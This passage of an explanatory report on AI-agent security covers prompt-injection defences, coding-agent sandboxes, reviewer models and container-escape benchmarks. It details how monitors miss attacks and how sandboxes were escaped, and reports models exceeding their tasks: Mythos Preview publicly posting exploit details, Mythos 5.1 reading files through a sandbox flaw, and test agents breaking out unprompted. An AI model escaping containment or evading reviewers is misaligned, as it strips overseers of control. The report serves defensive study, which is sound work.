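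| SEAgent on AgentDojo (Ji and colleagues) | 39.1%, 0% | 73.0%, 68.3% of tool calls correct, on another test |

The rates without a defence differ mainly because the researchers used different models, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the defences. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, which Progent cannot stop because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

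How much CaMeL lowers performance depends heavily on the model and the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average instead of 21.6. Most failures occurred because an agent committed to a plan before learning something that called for another step. The team's fix for systems with several agents lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average and reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero.

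These tests had CaMeL's data policies turned off. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the policies off and on. Two models completed 67% and 71% of the task runs without the policies, and both completed only 37.5% with them. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but at most about one attack in a hundred succeeded without them. The test may understate the policies' benefit, because in two-thirds of its combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never use, so the plan alone should be enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew the victim used CaMeL would choose attacks like those in the remaining third and try to corrupt the data.

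Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted. CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on the interpreter being correct, but the interpreter has no formal specification.

SEAgent's small average loss is harder to interpret, because Ji and colleagues measured it on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, and not on AgentDojo. The same policies could block many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, since many useful tasks involve reading something from outside and acting on it. Even on API-Bank, correct calls fell from 74% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools. In a rewritten version of API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unverified", before recording health data or booking an appointment. For systems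 with several agents, they demonstrated the defence on a case study and ran their larger performance test without any policies.

Newer models resist the standard attacks better, even without a defence. In tests of undefended models by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But these attacks were fixed, and the researchers point to a large public competition in 2026 in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. The GitHub attack also used a fairly simple prompt against what was then one of the most capable models.

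### One written policy, applied to the GitHub case

Invariant Labs published a small policy for the attack they had found, for use with their own product. In plain words, it reads:

> If the agent has used one repository in this session, deny any call that names a different repository or a different owner.

In the demonstration, the agent's first call lists the issues in the public repository, and the policy allows it. The second call requests a file in a private repository, and the policy blocks it because the repository name differs from the one in the first call. The policy would still allow the agent to open a pull request on the public repository, but the agent would have no private data to put in it.

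Suppose the user's public game depends on a private library, and a player reports a crash. The user asks the agent to find the cause. The agent reads the issue in the public repository, sees that the error comes from the library, and tries to open the library's code. The policy blocks that call too. The attack and the honest investigation consist of the same two calls in the same order. They differ only in whether the user or the stranger wanted the second call, which the policy does not check.

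The user could investigate the library in a separate session and carry the findings over by hand. Another policy could let the agent read both repositories but stop it from writing to a public one after reading a private one. That would allow the investigation and block the attack at the pull request, but the agent could not submit the resulting fix to the game.

The policy also relies on a complete list of the tools that access repositories. A call to a tool that searches all of the user's repositories at once might not name a specific one, so that tool would need its own rule. If the agent also has an email tool and outside contractors can write to a private repository, an attacker could plant an issue there that gets the agent to email the repository's code to someone. The policy would not block this, because the agent would have used only one repository.

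### Who writes the policies

All of these defences require someone to decide what an agent may do, which people find difficult. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers, who concede that users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approval requests. He adds that after two decades in application security he still has trouble with Amazon's cloud permission system. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same objection to Progent, whose guarantee depends on its policies being correct and complete.

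Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can write the policies. In their AgentDojo tests, GPT-4o wrote a policy from each user's request before the agent read any outside data. This policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. The rate fell to 1.0% when GPT-4o could also revise the policy and Progent accepted every revision, and to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. It stayed below 5% with each of the other models tested in place of GPT-4o.

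The 1.0% attack success rate depends on GPT-4o recognizing most of the injected instructions. Progent's guarantee does not apply to it, because a system that approves every expansion no longer limits what a misled model can permit. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that writes the policies, such as telling it to allow every tool, and these raised the success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but a well-trained agent already offers the same kind of statistical protection.

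The guarantee holds again if a careful person decides whether to approve expansions. Only 6% of the policy revisions on AgentDojo were expansions, so the person had few decisions to make. The test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would not, for instance, let an agent send money to just anyone. A user who clicks "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop may well approve expansions just as readily. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell these apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they wrote the rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

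Labels are easier to produce than rules because an operator labels each tool once rather than for every task. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels, which people then corrected. A debatable label, such as the one for Wikipedia, can affect every task that uses the tool.

Garby and colleagues automated the exceptions instead. Their agent, Randori, works much like CaMeL, but its planning model can allow specific outside data to influence a sensitive action. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the planning model can permit a payment based on that file. It makes these exceptions before it sees any outside data, so instructions planted in that data cannot influence them. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, while CaMeL with its policies on completed 18. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing the exceptions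 lowered Randori's score from 36 to 30.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The planning model had correctly inferred that the user wanted the file to determine the payment. A stricter policy would have blocked both the false request and every genuine one, so the user would have to confirm the recipient or keep a list of approved recipients.

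## Sandboxes for coding agents on developers' machines

A coding agent on a developer's computer calls tools and runs shell commands, and by default each command has the developer's full access to files, saved credentials and the network. Rules about individual tool calls give limited protection because one harmless-looking command can start many other programs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, can therefore have the operating system restrict the commands themselves.

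### What the operating system enforces

Before a coding agent runs a project's tests, the agent program (the ordinary software around the model) can compare the command's text with a list of approved commands. But the program can't tell from that text what the test files will do. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each file access and network connection as it happens, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts.

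On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandboxing mechanism. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a small program that isolates commands with namespaces, as containers do. A command run this way can change only certain folders and has no direct network connection. Codex adds a system-call filter. Claude Code offers an optional one that blocks a type of connection between programs on the same machine.

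Codex's Linux sandbox previously combined Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files, with a system-call filter that blocked the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap and a filter as the default. Like containers, these methods protect less against kernel flaws than gVisor or a microVM would.

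Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, the agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it, and the agent program checks them against its own permission rules. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore does not stop the built-in reading tool from opening it. Local tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments such as after every edit, also run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. Anthropic advises people who want one boundary around everything to run the whole agent program in a container or virtual machine.

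Codex asks for approval before any tool-server call that the server labels destructive. This helps only if the server's developer labelled it correctly.

The two products have quite different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Working folder and temporary folders |
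| Network access for sandboxed commands | Through a proxy, with no sites approved at first | None |
| On Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |
| Who reviews risky requests | A second model, on the Pro, Max and Team plans | The user |

Even after a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing. A company can configure Claude Code to refuse to start instead.

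### Reading a key and sending it

Suppose the developer's home folder contains a private key for logging in to her company's servers. She downloads a project with planted instructions to send the key to a stranger, and the agent follows them.

If the sandbox limits only the network, a command can read the developer's key but cannot send it. But without file limits, the command can also alter the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The altered script would run outside the sandbox, where it could send the key.

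If the sandbox limits only file access and blocks the key, a command can contact the stranger but can't send the key. It can still send the project's source code, which it has to read to do its job. The developer needs to limit both file and network access, and each exception to one limit can weaken the other.

By default, commands that Claude Code runs in its sandbox can read almost every file on a developer's computer, including those that hold keys and other credentials. To protect these files, the developer has to list them. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) says that the commands can read only the working folder, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation.

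The network proxy is therefore the main protection for her key. It checks the name of the site a command requests, but by default does not decrypt traffic. If she has approved all of github.com, a malicious command could upload the key to a stranger's repository. Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder instead of a credential, much as Ghosh's proxy does. Claude Code's proxy must decrypt traffic to replace the placeholder with the real value, and the setting for that is still experimental.

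### Approval by habit

A sandboxed agent can ask the user when it needs something its limits don't allow. Without a sandbox, it has to ask much more often, because any command could do damage. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists reducing "approval fatigue" as a reason for sandboxing. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to the software company TrueFoundry. This figure does not show whether users examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

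Developers often approve a coding agent's permission prompts without examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study, and changed the text of one prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

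Developers at their own computers may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. These differences don't explain the decline during a session as easily, and a developer can see far more than 50 prompts in a working day.

Users also write rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, almost half of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of the rules covered Python or Node.js, which can run any code the agent writes, so those rules allowed nearly everything.

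Such a rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox without the user's approval. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. In manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but there is no prompt if a rule already allows the command. Users can turn off these retries, and companies can do so for all their staff.

### A second model as reviewer

Both companies now offer automatic review, in which a second model approves or rejects actions. In Codex, this leaves the sandbox unchanged, and the reviewer replaces the user only for requests that already need approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox.

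*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions interrupted a person.

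The main agent is trying to finish its task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle. The reviewer has the narrower job of judging whether the action is safe and fits what the user asked for. It explains each refusal to the agent, and repeated refusals end the session. If the review process itself fails, the action does not run.

On OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its task. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection, or 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. They report that attackers in their own tests misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine,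 or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

Anthropic says that in Claude Code's version, auto mode, a classifier model checks whether each tool call is safe or risky. Auto mode does not depend on the sandbox. If the classifier refuses three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores very broad approval rules, such as one for all Python commands.

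In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Both missed another 110. Anthropic chose the commands and ran the comparison, but the gap is so wide that the classifier is very likely better than a tired user at catching obvious dangers.

The classifier has more trouble with subtler cases. In a pilot by Apollo Research, which planted attacks in records of real coding sessions, it missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's own earlier tests found that it missed 17% of real actions in which an agent exceeded its task. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, where many of the risky changes were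 file edits that did not go through the classifier. That rate is not an estimate for everyday work, but it suggests that the classifier does much worse when the user's intention is unclear.

In another test, Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But this is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

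Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but the sandbox is still off by default. Unless users turn it on, no operating-system boundary contains the mistakes of auto mode's reviewer. Codex has its sandbox on by default and asks the user to approve exceptions, which the user may do by habit. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff, turns on automatic review and limits which sites Codex can reach.

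### Flaws that widened an agent's access

Some of the easiest ways for attackers to get around these controls have been through a project's own files. Claude Code reads a settings file stored with each project so that a team can share one configuration, but anyone who can change the project can also change that file. Donenfeld and Vanunu's *Caught in the Hook* (2026) describes three flaws that their team at the security company Check Point found in this arrangement.

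In the first flaw, a downloaded project could include hooks that ran as soon as the user accepted a general question about trusting the folder, which did not mention the hooks. In the second, CVE-2025-59536, a project could approve its own tool servers, and their start-up commands ran before the user had answered. In the third, CVE-2026-21852, a project could redirect Claude Code's requests, which contained the user's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server, again before the user had answered. With such a key, the researchers could read files that the user's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace.

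The flaws were in how Claude Code obtained the user's consent. The sandbox would not have stopped the first two attacks, because hooks and tool servers run outside it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws between August and December 2025. Tool servers now wait for approval regardless of the project's settings, and Claude Code sends no requests until the user has accepted the folder. For hooks, Anthropic made the warning clearer, which is a weaker fix because it depends on people reading it.

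Codex had a flaw in its sandbox boundary. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions before 0.39.0 could treat a folder chosen by the model as the area where commands were allowed to write. A misled model could therefore let commands write elsewhere on the computer. The flaw did not affect the block on network access. Since a fix in September 2025, Codex has set the boundary based on where the user started the session.

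Claude Code had a similar flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that the Linux sandbox failed to protect the project's main settings file if it was missing at start-up. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run with the user's full access the next time Claude Code started. Version 2.1.2 fixed this. Claude Code now puts an empty read-only file in place of a missing one while a sandboxed command runs.

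The network limit has failed too. SecurityWeek describes a flaw, CVE-2025-66479, that made Claude Code's sandbox allow all outgoing traffic when it was set to block all of it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan later found a second way past the same network filter, using a malformed site name, and says that Anthropic fixed it without announcing it.

Approved commands can also become dangerous. Cohen and Fogel describe such a flaw, CVE-2026-22708, in Cursor, another coding program. Cursor checked each command on its own against a list of safe ones, so it missed earlier steps that changed environment variables and so changed what a "safe" command did. Claude Code takes a precaution against a simple form of this. If a command sets a variable before running a program, Claude Code does not approve it automatically just because it is in the sandbox.

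### Permissions that outlast their task

A network approval that is safe when the user gives it can become dangerous later. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to contact a new site, a plain "yes" opens that site for the rest of the session, and "don't ask again" keeps it open in later sessions. If the agent then reads planted instructions, it can use the connection for a purpose the user didn't approve.

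Both products limit this in some configurations. In auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude Code can allow access to a site only while a single command runs. Codex's cloud version provides passwords and keys while it installs a project's software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the idea to files and tools with PORTICO, a system that sits between the model and its tools. For each task, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what is forbidden and which events end a temporary permission.

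In one example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program. At first it can use one source file, the tests for it and the command that runs them. It then finds it must also change a second file and asks for access. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary pass for that file and that kind of action. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it. PORTICO relies on events it can observe itself, such as a test result or a person's approval, so the agent cannot extend the permission by claiming it still needs it, or get a new one just by asking.

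To test cancellation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both finished all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread the second file, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six other cases, planted instructions told a model to reuse an old permission to write a file, alter the project's Git data or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the other version carried them out.

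These results show that cancellation works, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission, because the tests were set up to make it try. A third version also blocked all six by checking every handle before use, even though it still showed the agent a wide range of possible actions. Checking handles just before use therefore seems to matter more than hiding options from the model.

The main experiments compared PORTICO with simpler controls, using the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B:

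| Control | Runs with a forbidden action, in tasks with tempting files nearby | Ordinary coding runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools and files | 82% | 97% |
| Simple sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO without temporary permissions | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO | 0% | 87% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the contract PORTICO enforced also defined which actions counted as forbidden. The last column is more informative because it shows that an agent restricted to its initial permissions could do little of the work, and that temporary permissions restored most of it.

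With PORTICO, agents still completed 161 of 185 ordinary runs, compared with 180 with the simple sandbox. In additional tests on real open-source projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the version that never withdrew permissions. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and some models did not request it again. In the main test on real projects, agents completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action under every control, even full access, so that test showed no security benefit from PORTICO.

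Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. If a contract allows too much, PORTICO will too. PORTICO can also supervise only the commands and tools that go through it. Cancelling a permission does not remove what the agent has already read. A file's contents stay in the conversation after access ends, and the agent could still send them out if it later got permission to use the network.

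## How well containers hold against known flaws and capable models

The limits on a coding agent work only while its code stays inside the sandbox. On Linux, the sandbox usually relies on a container or on the kernel features that containers use. In 2024 and 2025, researchers found ways to escape containers through the software that connects them to GPUs.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container can't use a GPU without help, because the GPU's driver belongs to the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit includes helper programs that make the driver and the GPU available inside a container as it starts. These programs run on the host with root privileges, which means full administrative control, so the container's limits don't apply to them.

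Such a helper becomes a way out if someone can influence it from the container. *NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers did this in 2025. One helper inherited settings from the container image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts. Whoever made the image could therefore get the helper, which ran as root on the host, to run their own code. The attack needed only three lines of configuration in the image and no kernel flaw.

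This flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, though older versions were vulnerable only in one operating mode. Wiz reported it at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Operators who could not install version 1.17.8 could turn off the vulnerable helper.

Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. According to the security company ZeroPath, that flaw was a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after a program has checked it but before the program uses it. ZeroPath also lists a third flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in how the toolkit handled files. More flaws of this kind seem likely, because the toolkit needs root privileges and has to process containers that may be malicious.

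Anyone who ran other people's images on a GPU machine was at risk, even if the machine was kept off the internet, because the malicious code arrived inside the image. A company that ran only its own images was much safer, unless an attacker tampered with one or persuaded a developer to run a new one.

Wiz worried most about clouds where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. A malicious customer wouldn't have to break in first, because the provider already lets customers run containers. After escaping the container, the customer could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine. Wiz had already used similar flaws to show that it could reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host AI models.

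The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's warning that an attacker could gain higher privileges, tamper with data and disclose information. Wiz, which sells cloud security, wrote that thousands of organizations could be affected, but gave no count. MITRE's record includes a CISA assessment from 18 July 2025 that listed no known exploitation. CISA made it only three days after NVIDIA's bulletin, so it is weak evidence about later attacks.

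### Eighteen planted ways out

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether models can escape from containers on their own. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes how each test runs a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine holds a secret text, the flag, in a file outside the container, and the model succeeds if it submits that text. A model that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't reach the computers that run the test.

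The model gets a network connection and a command line in the container, usually with root privileges there. It is told to escape, but not which weakness the designers have planted. Nobody is watching for suspicious activity, so the model doesn't need to avoid detection.

Of the 18 public scenarios, four involve Kubernetes and related orchestration software, eight involve the programs that create and run containers, and six involve the kernel. Eight of the 18 rely on bad settings, such as a container with every privilege or with access to the channel that controls Docker. The other ten use published software flaws, the oldest from 2016 and the newest from 2024. A security expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5, and two others, rating independently, largely agreed.

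Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens here are the word fragments in which models read and write text.) GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best:

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Kinds of weakness | Attempts in which each of the two succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
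| 1 and 2 | 6 | Excessive privileges, access to the host's files or processes | Nearly all |
| 3 | 7 | One dangerous privilege, or a known flaw in the kernel or container software | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | Known flaws in Kubernetes | None |
| 5 | 3 | Two complex kernel flaws and one in a container engine | None |

The "nearly all" in the first row follows from the two models' overall scores. Both succeeded in about half of all their attempts, which is possible only if they almost never failed at the six easiest scenarios. None of the nine models solved any of the five scenarios at levels 4 and 5.

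Smaller models did far worse overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. It stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and in nearly half of its attempts it wrote something that looked like a refusal. Its score therefore reflects its willingness as well as its ability, so an operator shouldn't assume that it would still fail if an attacker found a way to keep it working.

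On average, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by a similar number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker can afford to repeat them. If a model exploits a particular flaw in 40% of independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Telling the model which flaw to look for also helped at first. These hints roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios, while GPT-5 gained little from them once it had used about 100,000 tokens.

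These results were out of date within two months, when Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, including the five that no earlier model had solved. It succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, or 84%, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.5. The higher token limit probably explains part of the improvement, but Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit and each succeeded in only about two-thirds of their attempts.

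In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox while trying to break out and could no longer run commands. The other new models did the same in about half to two-thirds of their failures. Such a crash would help a defender because it stops the agent and is easy to notice. An operator who automatically restarts crashed sandboxes without investigating would miss the warning and give the agent another try.

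### What planted weaknesses can show

The benchmark shows that a capable model can find and exploit a known weakness without help. An operator who leaves Docker's control channel open to a capable, determined agent should expect it to escape. Marchand and colleagues point out that much open-source agent software and much of what developers run on their own machines relies on ordinary Docker containers, where such mistakes are common.

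Each of the benchmark's 18 scenarios has at least one way out, and an operator could close them all by correcting settings and installing updates that have been available for years. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a model would escape from a container without these weaknesses. The published flaws also have public write-ups and sample attacks, which the models may have seen in training, so a high score partly reflects recall. Finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, is a different task. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in the first round used a flaw that was already public.

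But real operators make mistakes, and the benchmark's designers did too. During development, models found four unintended ways to the flag. Two used default login credentials in the virtual machine, and the other two used kernel flaws that the designers had overlooked when they chose an old kernel for a different flaw. The designers have since closed these routes. If security specialists building a test of escapes left gaps, a busy software team probably will too.

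AISI later found more direct evidence when its staff spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for insecure settings. They found several problems that nobody had planted, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff guided the search, it doesn't show what an agent could have found and exploited alone from inside a sandbox.

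### Claude Mythos Preview's escape

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox during internal testing. According to Futurism, a simulated user had told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher in charge. After escaping, the model developed a further exploit to reach the internet through a system that was supposed to contact only a few services, and it emailed the researcher.

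It also posted details of its exploit on public websites. The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) covers the email and the posts but leaves out the instruction to escape, so readers could easily think the escape was the model's own idea. The escape was a test of ability, which the model passed. Only the posts went beyond what the user had asked for, which makes them more worrying as behaviour than the escape, even though they took less skill. OpenAI's test agents, by contrast, had not been told to escape when they broke out in July.

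Anthropic says the model didn't access its own weights, which were on a different computer. The Next Web doesn't identify the type of sandbox or the flaw, so it is hard to tell whether the model got past a strong barrier or a badly configured one. The model seems to have reached the internet through a permitted service that had more network access than its operators intended.

A later model, Mythos 5.1, used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment while an outside partner was testing the model. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it suggests that models will also use sandbox flaws during tests that aren't about escaping.

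### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test of hacking ability, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no planted weakness. The machines mostly run Windows, and the test doesn't involve escaping from a container. It is still relevant to sandboxes because an agent that can't break out of one may be able to attack other machines on its network.

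Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate account systems for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs security software on its computers. The models started with a computer on the network but no login credentials. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part of the network, and received no other guidance.

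On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and cost $429.

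AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In April, AISI had tested Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network and concluded only that the model could attack such systems once it had access to them.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack on a similar company:

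- OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off.
- The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that keep credentials in a separate, virtualized area, because they didn't work well in a network of virtual machines.
- The computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal services directly, when they should first have had to take over the machines on the network's outer edge.

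The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result. AISI says the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no credentials. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are past the outer defences, but not whether they could have got past them on their own. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The models had no internet access during the runs, which made the task harder in one respect because they couldn't look anything up.

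All 23 successes were against the same network, so they show that the models are very consistent, but not how many other networks the models would defeat. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

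*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more cautious. It reports that in Irregular's own tests the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network had some protections turned off.

GPT-6 Astra's ability to find new flaws is a more direct concern for containers than its success on a Windows network. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. A model that can find new kernel flaws could in principle escape from a perfectly configured, fully patched container. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure whether a model can find such flaws.

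Haigh expects models with similar hacking ability to be available for anyone to download during 2027. Users could then run them without the provider's safeguards or monitoring, much as AISI did in this test. He advises organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

### What a microVM would add

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient isolation for an agent. They cite NCSC guidance that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, should be the minimum barrier, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need. Wiz gives similar advice for services with many customers.

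Running each agent in its own microVM would make most of the benchmark's escapes far less useful. An agent that exploited a kernel flaw would control only its own guest kernel, on a virtual machine that held no other customer's data. The same applies to the NVIDIA flaws if each customer's containers and GPU helper run inside that customer's own virtual machine. A Kubernetes account with excessive permissions, one of the easiest weaknesses in the benchmark, would still be dangerous because the cluster would accept the account's requests even from inside a microVM.

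A microVM needs little extra start-up time or memory, but DeepSeek's figures suggest that fewer sandboxes may fit on each machine. The extra machines are probably cheap compared with the damage from one escape if a company runs a few hundred agents. They could be a major expense for a company that trains models in hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, so such a company may reasonably use containers for jobs that have no secrets and no route to anything important.

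Firecracker was designed without GPU support, so a cloud that rents out GPUs needs a fuller type of virtual machine, with more code for an attacker to examine. Many cloud servers are already virtual machines, and running another one inside them can be slow or cause conflicts. Such a conflict forced AISI to give up the Windows protections in Zero Energy.

Virtual machines also have flaws. Firecracker exposes less of the host's kernel than a container does, but it still relies on that kernel, and a model that finds new kernel flaws might find one in the part Firecracker uses. There is no success rate for virtual machine escapes to compare with the container results. SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on the hypervisor, and the models it tested had no reason to try one because the flag was already inside the virtual machine.

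Bad settings are a more immediate problem. The default credentials that models found during the benchmark's development would have let them into the virtual machine, however secure its hypervisor was. A sandbox can also reveal information that helps an attacker. When AISI asked an agent to explore its sandbox, the agent identified the organization running it, an employee's full name and AISI's cloud provider. The name came from a username in the container's network settings, which a stronger barrier around the container would not have hidden.

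A microVM also doesn't restrict where an agent can connect. In another exercise, AISI used virtual machines to separate its test agents from the rest of its systems, but the agents could reach the internet and acted on outside parties. Containing them would also have required egress control.

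## How OpenAI's test agents left their sandbox in 2026

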